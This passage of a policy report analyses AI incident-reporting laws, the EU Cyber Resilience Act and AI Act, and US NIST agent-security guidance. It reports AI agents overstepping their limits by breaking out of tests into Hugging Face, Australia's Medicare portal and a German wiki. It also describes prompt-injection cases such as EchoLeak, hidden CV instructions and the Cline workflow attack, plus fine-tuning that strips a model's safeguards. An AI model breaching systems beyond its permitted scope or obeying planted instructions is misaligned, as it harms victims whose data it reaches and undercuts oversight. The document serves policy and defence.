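| CIRCIA, the US critical-infrastructure reporting law | The organisation attacked, to CISA | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred: about 18 September | The victim was not American, and the rule was almost certainly not in force in June |

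New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but 2026 amendments brought its definition of an incident close to California's. New York's definition would probably also exclude a breach with no injuries. The law covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so it might not apply to an unreleased model that a company tests only in other states.

The EU AI Act's definition of a *serious incident* covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Opening a few files of aggregate statistics does not meet this definition. The Act could have mattered more in the Hugging Face case if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market by mid-July, because the exclusion for testing before release would then be harder to invoke.

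The Cyber Resilience Act requires a company to report when attackers exploit flaws in its own products, so in the Hugging Face case the duty would fall on the software maker that OpenAI warned on 6 July. The Act's definition of exploitation also refers to a "malicious actor". It is unclear whether an agent trying to finish a test counts as one, or whether its developer does if nobody there wanted the attack.

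CIRCIA requires the victim to report. CISA, which administers the law, had postponed the final rule to May 2026, and a major federal rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication. If the law had covered Services Australia, the 72-hour reporting period would probably have started on 15 September, when staff confirmed the flaw. A duty on victims works for an organisation like Hugging Face, which noticed the attack itself, but it would not have helped the two organisations that learned of Anthropic's break-ins from Anthropic.

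### What a better reporting duty would include

None of the five laws would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Under SB 53, the report would have gone to an emergency office in California, which has no evident reason to know whom to contact in the Australian government. A useful law would require the developer to tell both the affected organisation and a regulator. It would also need a designated contact in each government, so that the warning doesn't wait in an inbox that staff check once a day.

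The threshold for harm matters more than the deadline. Even if SB 53 had required a report within an hour, the Medicare breach would probably still have been exempt. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a company's agent gained access to someone else's system without permission, regardless of the damage. This would have covered all the incidents in the first table, while excluding the many failed attempts and ordinary visits to public websites that could otherwise overwhelm a regulator. There would still be many reports, since by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

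Some warnings come before anyone outside the company is harmed. If the law had also covered agents taking over a developer's internal systems, a 72-hour deadline from the 5 July alert would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. A report might not have prevented the attack, because an official would have had to understand it and respond within those three days. But having to write one might have made OpenAI's managers look harder at what their staff had found. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not at the time understand the significance of the agents' communications.

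A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. It even slightly favors careless companies, because the deadline never begins to run for a company that never checks its logs. The remedy is a separate duty to monitor tests and keep the records. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, with an alarm for unintended internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company warn the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours.

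Under SB 315, Illinois's audit law for frontier AI, an auditor could check whether a developer's monitoring covers internal tests, who receives its alerts and who has the authority to stop a run. Audits happen too rarely to replace prompt reports, but they can find a missing alarm before an agent does damage. California's SB 53 provides a weaker check. It requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries, which they write themselves, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

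Testing by outsiders creates another gap in reporting. The UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the permitted scope in a test that began on 25 July. The test used a controlled imitation of a real network. If the models had reached a real network, the institute might have known before the developer did, and a law that binds only developers would not have required the institute to tell anyone.

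### Voluntary disclosure and the federal protocol

In September, OpenAI began setting its own rules for disclosing incidents, after outsiders exposed another one. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. By 18 September, it had promised to publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

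These deadlines are useful, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. On the day the press reported the deadlines, Australian officials did not know whether the Medicare breach fell into either category, and they worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government did. The chief information security officer at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A victim may also have reasons to keep an incident quiet, so a law should not let the company and the victim postpone disclosure indefinitely.

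The US government has so far discussed a reporting system but not adopted one. At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force planned a system in which AI companies would give the government early warnings and regular notice of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House account carried by NDTV. The Force met again on 12 November. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The published accounts of the two meetings do not define an incident or mention a deadline or penalty.

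The November meeting also considered how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some of that protection. It lets companies monitor their networks for threats and share technical details of attacks with each other and the government, and it protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Congress let the law lapse in the autumn of 2025, then restored it through short extensions. When Constantin wrote on 13 November, it was due to expire in December and Congress had not yet renewed it.

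Losing it would make companies' lawyers more cautious about sharing. But sharing under the Act is voluntary, so renewing it would not have required OpenAI to contact anyone. The Act is also better suited to companies describing an attack method than to companies admitting responsibility for the attack.

Australia has gone further in principle. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* quotes Albanese as saying that they include mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. However, the recommendation's wording, given in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.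 OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome such a law, and acknowledged that they can currently choose whether to notify victims.

### Legal protection for companies that report

A company that reports a break-in by its own agent gives evidence to prosecutors, regulators and anyone who might sue. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to say as little as possible until they know all the facts. If the law prevented prompt reports from being used against the company, victims might learn of break-ins sooner and other developers could check for the same fault. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, says Australia is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties.

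The Medicare case only weakly supports this argument. Kwon said the delay occurred because OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and because staff saw the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He did not cite legal risk. It may still have contributed, since a company is unlikely to admit that it feared a lawsuit, and HotNews.ro reports that OpenAI's legal team helped prepare the email. But a fixed deadline would have addressed the reasons Kwon gave without immunity.

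Protecting companies that report attacks could, however, reward negligence. Suppose a law had given OpenAI immunity for everything connected with the Hugging Face attack because it gave notice within a day of detecting it. Hugging Face could not then have sued over the decision to let the test continue after the 27 June alert, and OpenAI would have had less reason to improve its response to the next alert. These alerts do not prove that OpenAI was legally negligent, but a court should be able to consider them.

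Victims deserve stronger protection than the companies whose agents attacked them. A bank that reports an intrusion has usually suffered a crime, and its report helps other banks. The proposals at the Force's November meeting were for such victims. Extending the same protection to AI developers would be a much bigger concession, because they chose the model, the test and the barriers around it.

Existing law partly protects those who report. CIRCIA bars lawsuits based solely on the submission of a report and keeps the report itself out of evidence, but it doesn't protect records that existed before the report. Under a similar scheme in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the regulator may still record the violation. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes.

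A law for AI developers could combine these ideas. If a company reported promptly and completely, told the victim and kept its logs, the law could bar the use of its report as evidence and reduce any fine. Investigators could still examine the logs, the alerts and the decisions of its staff. Under such a law, OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face on 20 July without fear that the warning would be used as evidence, but would still have had to answer for what it did after 27 June and 5 July.

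## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

While reporting rules apply once something has gone wrong, two EU laws from 2024 govern how companies build and run their products. The *Cyber Resilience Act* covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, with or without AI. The AI Act covers AI specifically and applies its strictest security rules to sensitive uses such as hiring. In December 2026, the main product-security duties in both laws were still at least a year from taking effect, so how they would apply to a flaw like EchoLeak has to be inferred from the texts.

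### What the maker of a product must do

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates *products with digital elements*, such as apps, programs and devices, supplied commercially in the EU. Most duties fall on the *manufacturer*, the company that develops a product (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. For an AI product, this is usually the integrator. The Act's duties do not depend on how much computing was used to train the model.

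Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must assess its product's security risks, considering both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable uses. The manufacturer of an email assistant would therefore have to consider what strangers might write to it. The Act also sets requirements for the product itself and for how the manufacturer handles flaws.

| Requirement | A failure it addresses |
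|---|---|
| Secure design, which protects data and gives attackers few openings | The gaps in Copilot's link filter and its list of permitted sites |
| Secure default settings | A model server that answers strangers as soon as someone installs it |
| A *software bill of materials*, a list of at least the main components | A malicious connector inside a product whose maker has lost track of its parts |
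| A contact for security reports, a policy for handling them, and repairs without delay | Reports that go unanswered, as Khan's did at Cline |
| Free security updates through a support period | Customers left with a version that has a known flaw |

Secure defaults would not have prevented the Cline attack, because Cline had switched one off.

The support period must last at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. Few AI developers keep a hosted model available for five years, so an integrator may have to replace the model during the support period and check the product's security again.

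Most manufacturers can assess their own products before attaching the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules. Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important", including browsers and password managers, face stricter procedures. An AI browser might therefore need an outside assessment while an email assistant does not, even if the assistant has access to more confidential material.

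National *market-surveillance authorities* enforce the Act. They can demand documents, order a manufacturer to correct a product, and take the product off the market. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act is the first measure considered so far that could routinely force an integrator to redesign a finished product.

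The reporting duties are already in force, but the product duties apply only from 11 December 2027. A product already on the market before then is exempt from the product duties unless someone substantially modifies it later.

The Act also lets companies release unfinished software for a limited testing period if they label it clearly. AI companies often launch agents as "previews" or "betas", so authorities will have to decide how long a test can last. Agents that a company runs only internally are not on the market, so the product duties would not have covered the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke out of their tests.

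### Which cloud services count

Many AI products do most of their processing on remote servers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing if the manufacturer designed the software or was responsible for its design, and if the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A phone app that needs its manufacturer's own database meets both conditions.

A standalone cloud service falls under the NIS2 Directive rather than the Cyber Resilience Act. NIS2 requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage security risks across their operations. An inference provider that hosts an open-weight model for other companies' products is therefore probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act, though NIS2 may cover it. The resellers that Moore traced to home internet connections would be too small for NIS2's general rule, and their customers' prompts would have little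 protection from either law.

### The AI Act's security duties

The AI Act calls the company behind a system its *provider*, which here usually means the integrator. The duties the Act sets for AI systems depend mostly on how the system is used. A system is *high-risk* if it is intended for a listed purpose, such as hiring, education or access to essential services, or if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's developer.

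| Article | Whom it binds | Main security duties |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Make the system resistant to attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance |
| 25 | Companies in a high-risk system's supply chain | Share information and technical access; take over the provider's duties after certain changes |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months |
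| 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Test the model against attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address several kinds of attack where appropriate, including poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name indirect prompt injection, but it does cover attempts to alter a system's output, and hidden text in a CV that tells a recruitment tool to approve the candidate is plainly such an attempt. The article would apply to the recruitment tool because that tool would be high-risk, but not to an ordinary email assistant with the same weakness, even if the assistant could leak all of a firm's mail.

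Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The earlier provider must then cooperate. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. An earlier provider that clearly ruled out high-risk uses has no such duty.

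The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or services, specifying the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

Article 55 works differently because whether it applies depends on the model itself. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training exceeded the EU threshold. Article 55 is well suited to addressing weight theft and weaknesses in the model, but it doesn't require the developer to inspect the permissions in every customer's product.

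### The Omnibus dates and the Commission's powers

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It delayed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

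*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for systems already on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 rather than January 2028. A significant design change ends the exemption, and AI products usually undergo one before long.

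The delay does not apply to developers of general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, although they had two more years to comply for models already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

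The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose model and product come from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT's Deep Research agent and Claude for Chrome. National authorities would usually still supervise a Microsoft product built on an OpenAI model, so two assistants with the same flaw could have different regulators.

The AI Office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. It can inspect business premises, although it may need a judge's permission. It can also make a company's promises binding and charge a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. These powers are much stronger than those Biden's reporting survey gave the US Commerce Department. But until Article 15 applies, the office has few security rules to enforce against AI systems themselves.

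### One assessment for two laws

A recruitment tool that customers install could be both a product with digital elements and a high-risk AI system. Authorities must treat such a tool as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

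A manufacturer that uses the shortcut must still cover AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, in its risk assessment, and its tool must still meet Article 15's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. Complying with Article 15 does not establish compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. For the listed uses, the two sets of duties begin nine days apart in December 2027, so companies have good reason to prepare for them together.

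The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure. However, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure can apply to the security requirements if the tool falls into one of that Act's "important" or "critical" categories and the AI Act would let its provider rely on an internal check.

Both laws state broad goals and leave much of the detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is optional, but a company that uses another method has to justify it.

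The Commission requested AI Act standards in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. In July 2026, the Omnibus still cited their delay. For the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission requested 41 standards in 2025, with deadlines from August 2026 to 30 October 2027. The last group covers general technical measures and is due only six weeks before the product duties begin.

In January 2026, the standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a European standard on securing AI models and systems. It covers threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, so it is already useful to integrators. But a European standard becomes harmonised only if it is written in response to a Commission request, and following EN 304 223 does not by itself create a presumption of compliance.

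The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. That could save small companies a good deal of duplicated work, but it also adds to the workload of standards bodies that are already late.

### A cloud assistant like Copilot

Many customers install the office programs that contain Copilot on their own computers. The Copilot functions in those programs need Microsoft's cloud service to work, so the service probably counts as part of those products under the Cyber Resilience Act, with Microsoft as the manufacturer.

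If the product duties had applied in 2025, Microsoft would have had to protect customers' data, limit the ways Copilot could be attacked, and repair EchoLeak without delay. An authority could have examined the risk assessment behind Copilot's design and asked whether the repair was difficult enough to justify taking four months. It could also have required changes to the link filter, which no American measure discussed so far would have done.

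It is less clear whether the Act applies when a customer uses the assistant only through a web browser. A regulator might treat this as a standalone cloud service and apply NIS2 instead. The Act's definition could therefore lead to the odd result that the same flaw falls under different laws depending on how an employee accesses the assistant.

The Act also leaves the main design choice to the manufacturer. Microsoft could decide in its risk assessment that filters were enough, and reject Reddy and Gujral's proposal to restrict mail from unknown senders. An authority could disagree, but it would need the technical knowledge to explain why.

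The AI Act would usually add little, because summarising office email is not a high-risk use. OpenAI would have duties under Article 55 if its model were large enough, but those duties would not cover Microsoft's link filter.

If a firm starts using the assistant to rank job applicants, however, Article 25 of the AI Act may make the firm the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for its resistance to attack. If Microsoft had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to hand over documentation or give the firm access for testing. The firm would then be legally responsible for filters it could neither inspect nor change. A cautious firm would instead buy a tool designed for recruitment, which may be what lawmakers intended.

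### A downloadable coding agent

A coding agent that runs on the user's computer is easier to classify as a product. Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies to a free, open-source agent like Cline depends on how its maker earns money. If the maker uses the free program to sell a business version or other services, it is probably supplying the program commercially, and would then have the full duties of a manufacturer.

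Such a company must give users a contact point that isn't solely automated and have a procedure for handling reports of flaws, so it would struggle to defend leaving security reports unanswered. But the weakness Khan reported was in the workflow that sorted Cline's bug reports, not in the program that users installed. The duty to repair flaws applies to "vulnerabilities of that product", and Cline's lawyers could have argued that the workflow was not part of the product.

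The Act probably reached the publishing system through other provisions. Manufacturers must take their risk assessment into account when they produce and deliver a product as well as when they design it, and a workflow that lets strangers reach the publishing credentials is a risk to delivery in the ordinary sense of the word. The Act also requires secure distribution of updates and treats an incident as severe if it could put malicious code into a product. Still, the Act would be clearer if it stated that the duty to act on reports extends to build systems.

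The Cyber Resilience Act would mostly not cover GitHub and npm, because hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. It would also mostly not cover someone who publishes a free connector without making money from it. The malicious Postmark connector could therefore have reached users without anyone in the supply chain having a manufacturer's duties.

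If a company had built that connector into its own product, it would have had to exercise *due diligence*, meaning reasonable checks on parts from outside suppliers. The Act suggests checking for a CE mark, a history of security updates, or entries in a vulnerability database, or running extra tests. The connector's clean history would have looked reassuring, and only testing the new version or not updating automatically would have helped.

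The AI Act would not treat an ordinary coding agent as high-risk. It still requires the developer of the agent's underlying model to give integrators documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, which could include its vulnerability to planted instructions. An integrator might not act on that information, as the Cline case shows.

### An open-weight model that someone else has altered

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and someone else trains a copy on 10 million tokens of examples so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. If the original model passed the threshold for systemic risk, its developer has duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, even though the weights are public. The developer should therefore consider before release how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards.

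The stranger probably has no such duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For a model of fixed size, the share depends only on the number of tokens:

10 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.00007%.

Someone modifying the model would need to train it on about 5 trillion tokens to reach one third of the original training compute. This threshold sensibly exempts thousands of small companies that adapt models to their work, but it also exempts nearly everyone who removes safeguards. The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor indicator of how dangerous the change is.

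The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar gap. It treats someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially as a manufacturer, but not a hobbyist who uploads an altered model for free. It is also unclear whether weights alone are a product, because the Act defines software as "computer code" and a file of weights is mostly a long list of numbers.

However, a company that sells an installable assistant built on the altered model is the manufacturer of the whole product and must exercise due diligence over the model. If it sells a recruitment tool, it is also the provider of a high-risk system and must address poisoning and manipulated inputs. It would also need a written agreement with the model's supplier, which would be difficult to get from an anonymous account on a download site. The practical answer is to avoid models from anonymous suppliers, and that may be the rule's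 most useful effect.

The Commission can order the original developer to withdraw its model, but nobody has an effective duty over private copies.

### When an update makes a new product

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change to a product is a *substantial modification* if it affects compliance with the product's security requirements or changes the purpose for which the product was assessed. The manufacturer may then have to assess the product again. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law) give the example of an update that adds a new way to enter data into an application. A patch that only reduces risk is not a substantial modification.

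By that test, an update that lets an email assistant read outside mail for the first time looks substantial. Replacing the model is harder to judge. The new model may resist planted instructions better overall but follow a few that the old one ignored, and the integrator may not discover this for months.

A manufacturer could also try to avoid the question by describing every likely future tool in its first risk assessment, because the recitals treat a change as substantial when the manufacturer had not foreseen it. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidance on what counts as substantial, and that guidance could count a change as foreseen only if the manufacturer had actually assessed its risks. It could also treat a new permission to send, delete or pay as substantial unless tests showed otherwise.

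Even clear guidance would not cover the customer's own choices. An administrator who extends an assistant's access from one mailbox to every mailbox in the firm greatly increases the risk but does not put a modified product on the market. The manufacturer's duty to consider foreseeable use helps a little, because the manufacturer should expect administrators to do this and could make the broad setting harder to choose. The administrator has no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, and Article 26 of the AI Act applies only if the use is high-risk.

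### Open-source projects and late standards

Open-source foundations objected to early drafts of the Cyber Resilience Act because the drafts might have made volunteers responsible for software that large companies use for free. The final law addresses much of this concern by exempting people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for, and free software that its makers do not use to earn money. Foundations and similar bodies that support commercially useful projects count as *stewards*, which must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities but cannot be fined.

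A start-up with a free AI agent and a small paid service may still have nearly the same duties as Microsoft, although authorities must consider its size when they set a fine. Volunteer maintainers may also receive long questionnaires from manufacturers doing their due diligence. In return, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component has to report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. For a project with two maintainers, a working fix from a large company could outweigh the burden of answering the questionnaires.

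The complaint about late standards is stronger. A company designing a product now for sale in 2028 does not know exactly what an authority will accept. Manufacturers of some "important" products can assess their own products only if they follow a harmonised standard or an equivalent. Until one is available, they must pay an outside body to do the assessment.

Defenders of the timetable can reply that standards are optional and that much good practice is already familiar. Companies can require a login on a model server, for example, without waiting for a European standard. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can also write *common specifications* with the same legal effect. These arguments justify keeping the Cyber Resilience Act's date. They also suggest that the AI Act's delay is a little generous, at least for basic controls such as logging and limited permissions.

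### Security that nobody can prove

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Companies that build products on language models know that the models may follow instructions planted in an email. Under a strict reading of the Act, an AI assistant might be illegal to sell if tests show that it follows the planted instructions in 1% of such emails.

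Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, makes a similar but broader objection. He focuses mainly on developers who use language models to design and run security infrastructure, and finds that the models' inherent weaknesses conflict with both good practice and legal duties. He thinks *symbolic AI*, which follows explicit rules and behaves predictably, would avoid most of these weaknesses. That is reasonable for a program that controls access to a network, but rules written in advance are a poor substitute for a language model that has to summarise incoming mail of any kind.

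His other remedies are more widely useful. They include putting secondary systems around the model and not using language models at all in some situations. The Act allows both. If a security requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the manufacturer can explain why and address the risk by other means, such as limiting the product to trusted environments.

The Act also helps by treating a flaw as "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", which include the rest of the product. If the assistant cannot load outside images or links and needs approval before it sends anything, a planted email might still produce a false summary, but it could no longer make the assistant quietly send the firm's files to a stranger. On this reading, the integrator has to show that little damage would result if the model obeyed an attacker,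 rather than prove that it never will. An inspector can test whether the damage would be small.

This seems the most sensible reading, though no court has yet confirmed it. It would also favour designs like CaMeL over adding more filters. However, authorities might accept a manufacturer's weaker argument that prompt injection is unavoidable in language models, so it can add a warning to the instructions and leave the permissions as they were. The Act could lend this argument some support, because it mentions informing users as one possible way to address a risk.

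## US agent standards and government purchasing

The EU's product rules will let an authority order changes to an AI product, but the United States has no equivalent. Its most detailed work on securing agents is voluntary guidance from NIST, which cannot fine anyone or take a product off the market. A company has to follow that guidance only when someone else requires it to. The federal government buys so much software that it can make the guidance a requirement in its purchasing contracts, without a new law.

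### What NIST has asked, drafted and finished

On 8 January 2026 CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the hijacking tests, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concerned agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, for instance by sending an email or deleting a file. It covered hijacking, backdoors and agents that pursue the wrong goal even when no one attacks them. CAISI also asked what a model's developer should tell firms that build on the model, and how a deployer can undo an agent's unwanted actions.

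*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reported wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are slowing their adoption. Most respondents thought established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

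CAISI runs NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which began on 17 February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, works on protocols that let different agents operate together, and funds research into agents' identity and security. Its guidelines are voluntary.

A separate NIST project deals with agent identity. The draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposes building working examples from commercial products to show firms how to identify their agents, limit what each can do and log its actions. NIST received more than 600 responses and in October published ten design tenets based on them.

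The last piece of work is a set of *control overlays*. Each one lists the security controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. The controls come from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, which contains more than a thousand controls and refinements, from account management to backups. Federal agencies must already choose from this catalogue to protect their own systems. NIST plans five overlays, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI (which scores or classifies things, such as suspicious payments), single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

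| Work | Newest document | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Summary of responses, May 2026 | Final, but it reports other people's views |
| Agent identity | Ten tenets in a blog post, October 2026 | No practice guide yet |
| Control overlays | Annotated outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | No full public draft of any overlay |
| Incidents during training and testing | Ten practices, October 2026 | Published, voluntary |

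NIST had not finished any technical standard for agents. It had aimed to publish a draft of the first overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. More than a year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed nothing newer than the January outline, which doesn't cover agents. The project was renamed in October, after Trump's order on the term "super intelligence".

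NIST moved faster on its incident practices, which it issued with CISA and the National Security Agency about three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. But in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the document is written mainly for AI developers and offers little to the organisations their agents break into. The document's definition of an incident also excludes actions caused by prompt injection.

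### One agent, two kinds of login

A sales manager might ask an agent to email the March invoices to a customer. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent her username and password. It can then read all her mail, open every file she can open and write to anyone in her name. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in the customer's last message to send the payroll file too, the file and mail servers have no basis for blocking it, because the agent is logged in as her.

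The agent could instead have its own identity. When the manager signs in and approves the task, the firm's identity service issues a *token*, a digital pass that names both the agent and the manager. In this case, the token lets the agent read one folder and write to one address for 30 minutes. The servers check the token at every request, so they block access to the payroll file and reject all requests after the 30 minutes end.

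The difference matters again when something goes wrong and an investigator has only the servers' logs.

| Investigator's question | Agent used the manager's login | Agent had its own token |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the file? | The manager's account, which could mean her, the agent or a thief | The agent, acting for the manager |
| What had she approved? | Nothing in the logs shows this | One folder, one address, 30 minutes |
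| Did the agent try anything else? | Its other actions look like hers | Yes, and the logs include the refusals |
| Why did it do it? | Unknown | Unknown, unless the firm also kept the text the model read |

As the last row shows, a log of permissions can record that the agent tried to access the payroll file, but not that it did so because of an instruction in an email. Booth and colleagues so want to track where an agent's prompts and data come from as well. Those records have to be stored where the agent cannot alter them. The TechRadar article recommends relying on logs made by the system that receives the agent's requests, and treating the agent's own account as a claim to be checked.

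Most of the technology for this exists. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points to OAuth 2.0, a common standard for delegating access, and describes shared passwords and long-lived keys as problems that security staff have fought for decades. A short-lived token would have helped Cline, whose attacker used a credential that staff wrongly believed they had revoked. Narrow permissions are harder to provide, because in many products permission to read mail covers the whole mailbox, and the extensions that allow finer limits are newer. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST admits current technology does not fully meet all ten tenets.

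A narrow token also does not prevent an agent from misusing the access it allows. The agent could still send the customer the wrong invoices. One reader replied to NIST's post that every identity can be known and every permission valid while the agent drifts away from what its owner wanted. Frequent approval requests offer little protection either. NIST compares them to an existing attack in which criminals send someone repeated login requests until the person approves one.

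The project leaves out some kinds of AI systems involved in past security incidents. It covers agents a company runs for itself, including those that develop and release software, so a workflow like Cline's would be included. It excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, which is roughly what Copilot was doing when the EchoLeak attack worked. For now, it also excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, such as the one that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal.

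### How advice becomes a condition of sale

The most direct route is a contract clause. *Basic Safeguarding of Covered Contractor Information Systems*, a standard federal clause since 2016, applies to contractors whose systems hold non-public information about their government work. Its 15 requirements come from NIST guidance. One limits access to authorised users, "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", and devices, and another limits access to the kinds of transaction those users may carry out. Contractors must pass the clause on to many of their subcontractors, but not to sellers of ordinary off-the-shelf products.

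An agent is a process acting on behalf of a user, so the clause already covers it, though the fit is weak. An agent that uses the sales manager's login does only what she is allowed to do, and a contractor could argue that this satisfies the clause.

Cloud services face a stricter test, because a company generally needs FedRAMP authorisation to sell one to federal agencies. FedRAMP is a government-wide security programme based on SP 800-53. Its long-standing baseline for moderately sensitive data includes control AC-6, least privilege, which limits users and the processes acting for them to the access their assigned tasks require. The borrowed login would violate that control. An independent assessor normally checks the provider's controls, but the agency still decides which mailboxes to connect, and the provider's authorisation doesn't show whether that choice was sensible.

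The White House's Office of Management and Budget issues the main rules specifically for buying AI. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, the office told agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, keep the ability to monitor what they buy, and forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires testing before use, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. In December 2025 the office added M-26-04, which requires language model contracts to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

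These rules would do little to secure the mailbox assistant. Summarising office mail is unlikely to count as high-impact, and M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. An assistant inside Word might therefore fall outside the AI purchasing rules and be covered only by the general security rules above. An agency could still write the missing terms into its own contract, such as a separate identity for each agent and a requirement for approval before an agent sends mail.

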